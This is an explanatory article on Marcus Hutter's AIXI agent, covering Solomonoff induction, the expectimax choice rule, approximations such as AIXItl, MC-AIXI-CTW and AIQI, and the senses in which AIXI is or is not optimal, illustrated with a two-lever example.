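# AIXI: optimality, exploration, and the limits of an agent that stands outside its world

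## What problem is AIXI meant to solve, and which ideas does it build on?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it does not know in advance. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. AIXI assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate, initially favouring simpler ones, and uses these weights to plan. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers can use it as a definition of ideal behaviour and prove theorems about it.

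AIXI combines sequential decision theory, which explains how to act when the probabilities of all outcomes are known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which explains how to predict when they are unknown. In 1965 Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and Gregory Chaitin developed related ideas in papers of 1966 and 1975. Hutter introduced the combination in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000. A book-length treatment, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2005, and a gentler textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, in 2024.

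### The interaction loop

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Hutter supervised, gives the example of a robot. The robot's actions are motor commands and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

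The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. For the robot, that means everything it has sent and received since its first step.

A policy is a rule that takes any history and gives the next action or a probability for each action. "Turn left if the last image shows a wall, otherwise go straight" is a simple policy.

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept for every history and action. Examples include a slot machine that pays 1 with probability 0.3 on every pull and nothing otherwise, a chess opponent, and a city full of people. The only restriction at this stage is that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take.

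A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history. The probability of a history is the product, over its steps, of the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the percept.

### Discounting and value

The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, which can be very different from collecting the most reward at the next step. In the chess example in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times, so a good move may bring a reward only dozens of steps later.

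If the interaction never ends, the total reward can be infinite under many policies, so it cannot be used to rank them. The usual remedy is a discount function, which gives each time step k a weight γₖ, with the weights adding up to a finite number. Geometric discounting, the most common kind, uses powers of a constant. With the constant 0.99, each step of delay makes a reward count one per cent less.

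The effective horizon is the number of steps ahead that contain nearly all of the remaining weight. If the discount constant is 0.99 and "nearly all" means 99 per cent, the horizon is always 459 steps. If step k instead has weight 1/k², the horizon grows with time and is roughly 99t steps at step t.

With these pieces in place, the value of a policy in an environment, after a given history, is its expected discounted future reward:

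V = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

Here rₖ is the reward at step k, E is the average over all futures that the policy and the environment can produce together, and Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. Leike assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1 too. The policy of always pulling the lever of the slot machine above has value 0.3.

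Value also satisfies the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value now is a weighted average of the expected next reward and the expected value one step later. Anyone who knows the environment can therefore, in principle, find the best policy by working backwards from the horizon. This is planning, and Hutter wrote of it in 2000 that "there is nothing remarkable or new here". The problem is harder when the agent does not know the environment and has to learn it while acting.

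### Why the general problem is harder than the usual one

Most reinforcement learning theory makes learning manageable by assuming that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The latest observation, called the state, therefore contains everything the agent needs to make a good decision. The agent can learn such an environment by returning to the same state many times, trying different actions and averaging the results.

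The standard guarantees depend on the agent returning to earlier states. Leike cites a bound on the reward an algorithm loses while it learns. The bound grows in proportion to the number of states and to the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It guarantees nothing if there are infinitely many states or if the agent can get stuck in one.

Hutter designed AIXI for general reinforcement learning, which allows both and also allows the agent to see only part of what matters. Leike illustrates this partial observability with a trip to the supermarket, where the shopper has to remember what is missing at home because the shelves don't show it. Most Atari video games, a standard test for learning algorithms, don't pose this problem because the last few frames show nearly everything relevant.

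When the latest observation is not enough to describe an agent's situation, only the whole history is always a safe summary. But the history grows by one action and one percept at every step, so the same history never occurs twice, and the agent cannot average over repeated visits to the same situation. It needs hypotheses about how the environment works, which carry over from one situation to the next.

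Some environments also contain traps, situations from which no later action can recover the lost reward. An agent that loses an Atari game can start again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may be damaged beyond repair and learn nothing from the mistake. The usual theory excludes such cases by assuming ergodicity, which *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) explains informally as the absence of traps, meaning that the agent can always get back to where it was. Without that assumption, an agent can't safely learn by trying everything once.

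The remaining assumption is that the environment is computable, meaning that a program could calculate its probabilities. Leike considers this a weak assumption, because the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, calls a similar conjecture widely accepted but disputed. Roger Penrose, for example, has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can simulate.

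### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's theory deals only with prediction. A predictor reads a string of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, and at each point gives probabilities for the next one. Its predictions do not affect the string.

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each a weight. The probability it assigns to a string is the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign. This average is called the mixture, written ξ. For example, a predictor might give weight 1/4 to the hypothesis that a coin always lands heads and 3/4 to the hypothesis that it is fair. Before the first toss, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.625. After ten heads in a row, it gives heads about 0.9985, because the fair-coin hypothesis assigned that run a probability of only 1 in 1,024 and so lost nearly all its weight.

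For every hypothesis ν with weight w, and every string x, the mixture satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x)

The mixture assigns x a probability of at least w · ν(x), because the mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms and w · ν(x) is one of them. This property is called dominance. It means that if a hypothesis ν has positive weight w, the mixture gives positive probability to everything that ν does. If a hypothesis has weight zero, no amount of evidence can raise its weight, even if the hypothesis is true.

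Solomonoff chose the hypotheses and their weights using a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it. Switching to a different universal machine changes these lengths by at most a constant, though the constant can be large.

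Now feed the machine a program made of random bits, each decided by a fair coin. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Solomonoff's prior M assigns to a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. Hutter and Leike both connect the rule with two old maxims. Giving short programs the most weight matches William of Ockham's preference for the simplest explanation. Keeping every program that reproduces the data in the sum matches Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts.

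M is a semimeasure, which means that, unlike an ordinary probability distribution, it can lose probability as a string gets longer. This happens because some programs print x and then nothing more, perhaps because they run forever without further output. If M(x) is 0.10, for example, the two continuations x0 and x1 might have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03. The missing 0.01 belongs to the programs that print nothing after x.

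The other difference is that M(x) can only be approximated from below. No general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will print x later. But one can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a total once its output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x), but one cannot tell how close it is. Functions that a program can approximate from below in this way, without a known error bound, are called lower semicomputable.

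Leike cites a result by Wood and colleagues (2011) that M is equivalent to a mixture whose hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, with weights proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the hypothesis. This class includes every computable probability distribution, so M dominates them all.

Dominance limits how many mistakes a predictor based on M can make. Suppose a program of ℓ bits generates the string, and the predictor always chooses the symbol to which M assigns the highest probability. Each time it is wrong, M had assigned the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the string so far at least halves. But by dominance, M never assigns the string a probability below 2^(−ℓ), the weight of the true program. The predictor can therefore make at most ℓ mistakes, however long the string is. Leike derives a slightly looser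 limit of about 1.4ℓ for this case from a more general theorem that also covers random data.

When the data are random, a predictor using M never stops making mistakes, but M's probabilities approach the true ones. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, reports that the expected deviations, summed over the whole infinite sequence, stay below a constant. M's probabilities also approach the true ones for statements about the entire future. In a world where all ravens are black, for example, the predictor assigns ever higher probability to this claim, although it has only ever observed finitely many ravens. But Leike notes that the probability M assigns to the correct next symbol of a computable sequence approaches 1 more slowly than any computable rate.

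### From prediction to action

An agent's actions change what it sees next, so Solomonoff's predictor cannot be used unchanged. In 2000, Hutter extended the universal mixture to environments that receive actions as inputs, then used it in place of the known, true environment that decision theory assumes. The agent plans as if the mixture were the true environment, and updates the mixture after every percept. Hutter took the mixture's convergence to the true environment as strong support for the agent's optimality, but admitted "certain difficulties" in proving in what sense the agent is optimal.

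Hutter called AIXI a formal solution to the problem of artificial intelligence, meaning a rigorous definition that singles out one answer. In 2012 he described it as closer to a theory than to an algorithm. Researchers have built scaled-down approximations, one of which learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules. Leike points out that neural-network systems easily outperform such approximations. He advises reading AIXI as a description of what a strong learning agent does, without the computational detail, rather than as a plan for building one. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine.

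Under this definition, the agent and its environment interact only through the agent's actions and the percepts the environment sends back. Leike calls this the dualistic model and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or a video game. Aslanides describes an agent that "plugs in" to an environment, which one can think of as a game simulation. AIXI is like a person playing a console game from outside it. The screen supplies the observations, the score supplies the reward and the controller carries the actions.

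## How does AIXI choose an action?

AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments that fit its history. To find it, AIXI considers every sequence of actions and percepts that could follow, up to some horizon, and assigns each one a probability.

### The formula

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the choice at step t, for an agent that looks ahead to step m, essentially as follows:

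aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a is an action, e is a percept, and r is the reward in that percept. The brackets after each "max" or Σ contain what it ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that makes the rest of the expression largest. The last sum covers every program q that outputs exactly the percepts e₁…eₘ when a universal Turing machine runs it with the actions a₁…aₘ as input.

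The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The rightmost sum considers the agent's actual history plus one possible continuation up to step m. It adds up the weights, as in Solomonoff's prior, of all programs that output these percepts when given these actions. The total measures how probable the percepts are. If the only such programs had 10 and 12 bits, the total would be 1/1,024 + 1/4,096, or 5/4,096. A program that gets even one past percept wrong contributes nothing.

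The formula next multiplies this total by the reward in the continuation, then works backwards from step m. At each step, it adds up the results for all possible percepts, which amounts to a weighted average, because the agent can't choose the percept. It then takes the maximum over the actions that could come before that percept, since the agent does choose the action. Repeating these two operations back to step t, a procedure called expectimax, gives a number for each action available now.

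Each later maximum depends on the percepts before it, so AIXI plans a response to every percept it might receive. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but usually assumes that its opponent will make the best reply. Hutter (2003) notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI converges to this minimax strategy if its opponent plays that way, and can take advantage of a less rational opponent.

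The sum over programs must stay to the right of every maximum. If it came before the maximums over later actions, AIXI would plan those actions separately for each program, as if it would learn which program was true without needing any evidence.

This version adds up undiscounted rewards over a limited number of steps. Leike gives a version that multiplies each reward by its discount weight and lets m go to infinity.

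### Planning in the mixture

The programs in the formula are deterministic, but AIXI can also handle environments that involve chance. Veness and colleagues state that the last sum can be replaced by

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ(ν) 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

where ν ranges over all lower semicomputable environments and K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν. This is Solomonoff's mixture from the previous section, with actions as an additional input.

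The formula reduces to the definition in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), where AIXI is the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ. This means that after every history, AIXI follows the policy π with the highest value V(π, ξ).

Leike proves that a policy's value in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments, with weights updated on the history. AIXI therefore looks for a single policy that does well on average across the environments it still considers possible, even if that policy is not the best one for any of them.

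### How the weights change

After each step, AIXI updates the weight of every environment by Bayes' rule:

new weight of ν = old weight of ν × ν(new percept) / ξ(new percept)

An environment gains weight if it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. Both probabilities depend on the history so far and the action just taken.

Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two Turing machines connected by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape. AIXI's hypotheses describe only the environment's machine, so they take the agent's actions as inputs and predict percepts, never actions.

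AIXI learns about its environment from the results of its actions, not from the actions themselves. When it pulls a lever, it learns nothing about the lever until the payout arrives. This is because the probability its policy gives to each action doesn't depend on which environment is true, so these probabilities cancel when AIXI compares environments.

AIXI does the same updating when it looks ahead, so each imagined percept changes the weights it uses for the rest of that imagined future. It can therefore work out in advance what it would learn from an action and how much reward that knowledge would bring.

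### An example with two levers

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. Lever β always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent considers two worlds possible. In world A, which has weight w, lever α always gives a reward of 1. In world B, which has weight 1 − w, lever α always gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and values again lie between 0 and 1.

Pulling β forever has value 0.5. The alternative is to try α once and then act on the result:

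- In world A, the first pull pays 1. The agent now knows that it is in world A and keeps pulling α, for a value of 1.
- In world B, the first pull pays 0. The agent switches to β and receives 0.5 from the next step on, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The expected value of trying α is therefore

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.45 = 0.45 + 0.55w

The value of trying α exceeds 0.5 if w is greater than 1/11. With w = 0.2, it is 0.56. AIXI then pulls α even though it considers world B four times as likely and β's next payout of 0.5 is higher than α's expected payout of 0.2. It does so because the loss from one disappointing pull is small compared with a permanent gain.

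Waiting to try α doesn't help, because β gives the same reward in both worlds and pulling it leaves the weights unchanged. If w is above 1/11, waiting only delays the gain. If w is below 1/11, AIXI pulls β, learns nothing about α, and faces the same choice at the next step. It therefore never tries α, even if α would have given a reward of 1 forever.

The prior determines whether w starts above or below the threshold. Suppose each world corresponds to a single program. If the program for world A is three bits longer than the program for world B, w is 1/9 and AIXI tries α. If it is four bits longer, w is 1/17 and AIXI doesn't try it.

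The threshold also depends on the discount factor γ, and equals (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). It is 1/2 for an agent that cares only about the next reward (γ = 0), and falls to 1/101 at γ = 0.99 because a more patient agent has more to gain from what it learns.

Suppose instead that pulling α even once in world B means zero reward forever, whatever the agent does afterwards. Trying α is then worth 1 in world A and 0 in world B, or w on average. AIXI tries it only if w exceeds 1/2, whatever the discount factor. In this version of world B, the agent learns about α too late to act on what it learned.

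AIXI explores when its prior implies that exploring will lead to more reward, so it needs no separate instruction to try new things. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with the exploration bonuses common in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for novelty whether or not it is useful.

### AIXItl and its proof search

No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers have looked for computable substitutes. Hutter proposed one, now known as AIXItl, in the same 2000 paper that introduced AIXI. It considers only programs of length at most l and runs each for at most time t per step.

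Hutter considered restricting the environments to short, fast programs and leaving the planning unchanged, but he found this uninteresting in practice. In chess, the agent would be sure to beat only players that search every line of play by brute force, and such players are very poor if they have to move in a reasonable time.

AIXItl instead searches through programs for choosing actions. At each step, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it expects. AIXItl takes the action that comes with the highest estimate. A bad program could win this contest by always giving an enormous estimate, so Hutter admits only programs that provably never overestimate their value in the mixture ξ. The procedure is as follows:

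1. Before the first action, generate every string of a fixed length and keep those that encode a valid proof that some program never overestimates.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. At each step, run all remaining programs on the history for time t. Any program that fails to finish gets an estimate of zero.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, observe the percept and return to the third instruction.

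Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. AIXItl's computation time per step is of the order of t · 2^l. Even with l = 100, which allows only tiny programs, that is about 10^30 times t. The initial proof search usually takes far longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

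The guarantee also doesn't cover programs that act well but can't justify their actions with a high, provable estimate. Hutter doubted that good decisions and their justification become completely unconnected beyond a certain level of complexity, but conceded that turning the justification into a suitable estimate might take too long. In 2000, he compared the method to a person who weighs the consequences of several responses and picks the best, and judged it inferior to human thinking only in needing more computation time.

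### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that ran on ordinary computers. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's two impractical parts, the planning and the mixture.

MC-AIXI-CTW plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in computer Go. A full expectimax calculation has to consider every combination of actions and percepts. In the version of Pac-Man that Veness and colleagues used, with 4 actions and 16 bits of observation, looking four steps ahead means considering about 5 × 10^21 combinations, even without counting different rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures. It samples the most promising actions most often, but gives rarely sampled actions a bonus so that it doesn't dismiss them too early. With unlimited samples, its estimates converge to the expectimax values.

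For the mixture, it uses context tree weighting, an algorithm for predicting strings of bits. Its hypotheses are trees that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, if the last two bits were 1 and then 0, one tree might give the next bit a 0.3 probability of being 1. The algorithm learns such probabilities by counting. If a given context has been followed by three 1s and one 0, the algorithm gives the next bit a probability of 3.5/5, or 0.7, of being 1.

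Each tree has a weight of 2^(−code length), which favours small trees just as AIXI's prior favours short programs. The number of trees is enormous, but the algorithm computes their exact weighted average in time proportional to the trees' maximum depth. Veness and colleagues adapted the algorithm so that it uses action bits to predict percepts but never predicts the action bits themselves.

The agent was tested on nine small problems without being given the rules. In one of them, Tiger, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Finding the gold gives a reward of 10, meeting the tiger gives −100, and listening gives −1 and is accurate 85 per cent of the time. The expected reward for opening the door more likely to hide the gold is −6.5 after listening once, and about 6.7 after hearing the same answer twice. A good agent must therefore listen at least twice before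 opening a door, despite the penalty for listening.

Given enough experience and computation, MC-AIXI-CTW came close to optimal play on eight of the nine problems. The optimal policy for the ninth, Pac-Man, is unknown. The table shows how much experience and computation the agent needed for four of the problems.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
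| Finding the goal in a 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The agent matched or outperformed two earlier general-purpose learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison Veness and colleagues made. But most of the problems tested learning more than planning, and a much simpler planner that sampled futures without building a tree did nearly as well on most of them. The exception was a harder version of Tiger, in which the agent has to listen while sitting and then stand up before opening a door. On that problem, the full agent averaged a reward of 3.97 per step and the simpler planner averaged −0.97.

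In Pac-Man, the agent saw only its immediate surroundings in a maze with about 10^60 possible states. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are vulnerable.

Veness and colleagues named two main limitations. The trees predict badly when relevant information lies far back in the history or forms a complicated pattern, so the agent could not realistically handle camera images or sound. The agent also has to take random actions while learning, because it lacks the computing power to plan far enough ahead to see the benefits of exploration. In Pac-Man it planned four steps ahead. An agent that adds up four steps of reward would try lever α only if w exceeded 1/5, and one that looked a single step ahead would need w above 1/2. Random actions partly compensate for this short planning horizon.

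### AIXIjs and later approximations

In 2016, Aslanides released AIXIjs, a set of browser demonstrations that display an agent's beliefs as it acts. In the main one, the agent searches a 10 × 10 maze for a single dispenser, which gives a reward 75 per cent of the time. The agent starts with one hypothesis for each possible location. If it visits a tile and receives nothing, the weight on that location falls by about three quarters and the weights on the others rise. Shades of green show the weight shifting from visited tiles to unvisited ones.

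Aslanides also gave the agent a different set of hypotheses, in which each tile might contain a dispenser independently of the others. This agent kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser, because under these hypotheses the find gave no information about the remaining tiles. It collected less reward on average than the agent whose hypotheses all included exactly one dispenser. How long an AIXI-like agent explores therefore depends on its hypotheses as well as its planning.

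More recent work tries to avoid the computationally intensive search through possible futures. Kim and Lee's 2026 agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each available action based on what followed its earlier actions, without modeling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but chooses at random a small fraction of the time.

Kim and Lee built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on Kuhn poker, the 4 × 4 grid and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time on all three because it chooses actions much faster. The design of the comparison favours fast decisions. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee allowed MC-AIXI-CTW only 40 simulations per action on the grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW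 can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

These agents still work only on toy problems, but Genewein and colleagues see a possible connection between AIXI and large language models. Training a model to predict huge amounts of text can be viewed as approximating, with limited resources, the universal prediction that AIXI uses. Following the AIXI recipe would then mean adding explicit planning. Today's AI agents combine language models with search and further training on rewards, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how closely this follows the recipe.

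## In what sense is AIXI optimal?

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". He meant that no other program could learn or solve tasks in significantly fewer steps without knowing its environment in advance. He called this his main claim, but admitted that it must be stated precisely before anyone can prove it. Researchers have since examined several precise meanings of "optimal". AIXI satisfies some of them by definition, and no agent can satisfy others.

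Leike dismisses two demands as too strong. An agent can't collect the maximum reward at every step if its environment doesn't always offer it. It also can't follow the best policy for its environment from the start, because it would have to know which environment it was in.

### Bayes optimality

A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value under the same prior. AIXI is Bayes-optimal because it is defined as the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. The only thing left to prove is that such a policy exists, and one does if there are finitely many possible actions and percepts and the discount weights have a finite sum.

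AIXI still does worse, on average, than an agent that knows its environment. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that the best value in a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the best values in the individual environments. In the two-lever example, lever β always gives a reward of 0.5, while lever α always gives 1 in world A and 0 in world B. If world A has a weight of 0.2, an agent that knows which world it is in has an expected reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, while AIXI's is 0.56. The difference of 0.04 is the reward AIXI expects to lose by trying α to find out which world it is in.

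Hutter defends the idea of optimality by construction by comparing AIXI to the Bayesian solution of a slot-machine problem. Each lever of the machine pays out with an unknown probability. The traditional Bayesian approach initially treats all payout probabilities as equally likely and maximises expected reward. John Gittins found an exact way to do this in 1979, and many researchers regard his solution as optimal, although there are justified alternatives. AIXI also maximises expected reward, but it uses a prior over all computable environments.

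The value of the comparison depends on AIXI's prior, whose weights vary with the universal Turing machine used to measure program length. Hutter expected this choice to matter only slightly, but later work found universal priors under which AIXI behaves very badly.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weighted average to define intelligence. According to Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they first surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. They concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different settings. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula:

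Υ(π) = Σ(ν) w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Here Υ is the intelligence of policy π, ν ranges over the computable environments, and w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), so simpler environments get more weight. The original version does not discount rewards and includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Leike uses discounted values and AIXI's slightly wider class of environments.

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that records which rewards followed each action, takes the most promising action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random.

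A high score doesn't mean an agent gets the best result in every case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. The player receives the note for answering "Yes" and loses it for answering "No". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to answer "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might answer "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the most intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

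It takes one line to show that AIXI has the highest score. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments, so

Υ(π) = Σ(ν) w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

AIXI maximises the right-hand side by definition, so it also maximises the left. This is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent, because it gives no reason to think that Υ measures intelligence.

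Even AIXI's score is below 1, because the class includes an environment that always gives a reward of 0, whatever the agent does. No computable policy can equal AIXI's score, but some come arbitrarily close. With a discount constant of 0.99, a policy that copies AIXI for 459 steps and then does anything scores within 0.01 of AIXI. In principle, a finite table could store the necessary actions, one for every history the agent might encounter in those steps, although the table would be enormous.

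### Balanced Pareto optimality

Hutter's 2002 paper introduced another property that sounds different. A policy π is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every other policy π′,

Σ(ν) w(ν) · [V(π, ν) − V(π′, ν)] ≥ 0

In other words, after weighting, π′ loses at least as much to π in some environments as it gains in others. The sum equals V(π, ξ) − V(π′, ξ), or Υ(π) − Υ(π′). It is at least zero for every π′ exactly when π has the highest possible intelligence score, so balanced Pareto optimality is the same property as maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence.

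The new formulation does show how far another policy can outperform AIXI. Suppose that π′ does worse than AIXI in only one environment, λ. Hutter showed that its gain in any other environment η is then at most

(loss in λ) × w(λ) / w(η)

If the shortest program for λ is ten bits shorter than the one for η, λ has 1,024 times the weight of η. A loss of 0.0005 in λ could then allow a gain of as much as 0.512 in η. If η is simpler by ten bits, the gain can be at most 1/1,024 of the loss. The guarantee is much stronger for simple environments than for complicated ones, where other policies may do far better than AIXI while doing only slightly worse elsewhere.

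### Pareto optimality

Ordinary Pareto optimality doesn't use the weights, so it might seem a more objective standard. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy dominates it by doing at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy has at least as much expected reward in every environment and more in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average of expected reward than AIXI, because every environment has a positive weight, but AIXI has the highest weighted average by definition.

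Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary but not sufficient condition for an optimal agent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that repeats the same action forever.

The lever example shows how this can happen. A stubborn policy pulls α forever, while a flexible policy tries α once and switches to β if α gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, their values are as follows.

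| Environment | Stubborn policy | Flexible policy |
|---|---|---|
| World A: α always pays 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B: α always pays 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| World C: see below | 0.9 | 0 |

If worlds A and B are the only possibilities, the flexible policy dominates the stubborn one. World C pays 0 at the first step. If the agent pulls α at the second step, it receives 1 forever, and if it pulls β, it receives 0 forever. The stubborn policy does better in world C, so the flexible policy no longer dominates it when C is also possible.

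Leike and Hutter's proof constructs such an environment for any pair of policies:

1. Suppose that a policy π′ dominates π. It must do better than π in some environment, so there must be a history that both policies can produce and after which they take different actions.
2. Construct an environment that reproduces the percepts of this history up to the point where the policies part.
3. If the agent now takes the action that π would take, let the environment pay 1 forever. If it takes any other action, let the environment pay 0 forever.
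4. Both policies collect the same rewards before they part. Afterwards π receives the maximum reward and π′ receives nothing. So π does better in this environment, and π′ doesn't dominate it after all.

The new environment is computable even if the policies are not, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose at random, using an environment that rewards an action π is more likely to take than π′ is.

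These environments are contrived, but they count as much as any other under the definition of Pareto optimality. If π does better in even one environment, however complicated, it isn't dominated. Weighting the environments by simplicity avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 framework for agents that learn alongside other agents, still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results" in its appendix. The Pareto optimality result is correct, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

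### Learning the value of its own actions

A different kind of guarantee concerns what AIXI learns. Let μ be the true environment and π the policy that the agent follows. If μ belongs to the class, then with probability 1

V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0

as the history grows. The agent's estimate of the value of its own policy therefore approaches the true value. This is called on-policy value convergence. Hutter proved a weaker version in 2005, and Leike strengthened it in 2016.

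The proof relies on dominance, which ensures that ξ's predictions about the entire future approach μ's while the agent follows π. Values are averages of rewards between 0 and 1, so the values of π under ξ and μ can't differ by more than the predictions do.

Both values in the formula belong to the same policy, and another policy might do much better. Suppose the true environment is world A, but AIXI gave it a weight below 1/11 and therefore pulls β forever. AIXI correctly expects a value of 0.5 from the beginning, but it never corrects its low estimate of α, whose true value is 1.

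In Solomonoff induction, the predictor sees the same string whatever it predicts, but an agent's actions affect which evidence it receives. Hutter recognised that the convergence of ξ to μ was therefore not enough to show that AIXI comes to behave like an agent that knows μ.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of the class. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Kim and Lee proved that their agent AIQI, which keeps choosing some actions at random, eventually comes within a small margin of the best value. Their proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior gives non-zero weight to the process that generates its data.

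### Regret, heaven and hell

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses by not knowing the best policy in advance. The regret of π in μ after m steps is

R(π, μ, m) = (highest expected total reward of any policy) − (expected total reward of π)

Both totals are undiscounted sums over the first m steps. In world A, an agent that always pulls β loses 0.5 at every step, so its regret after 1,000 steps is 500. In world B, an agent that tries α once and then switches to β has a regret of 0.5, however long it continues.

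Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A class of problems is learnable if a single policy has sublinear regret on every problem in the class. Slot machines whose levers have fixed but unknown payout probabilities are a learnable class. According to Leike, the worst-case regret for k levers after m steps is on the order of √(km), so playing four times as long only roughly doubles it.

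No policy has sublinear regret in all computable environments. Hutter shows this with two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, α leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and β leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped.

| First action | Regret if α leads to hell | Regret if β leads to hell |
|---|---|---|
| α | m | 0 |
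| β | 0 | m |

Choosing at random doesn't help. If the agent takes α with probability p, its regret is pm in one environment and (1 − p)m in the other. These add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more.

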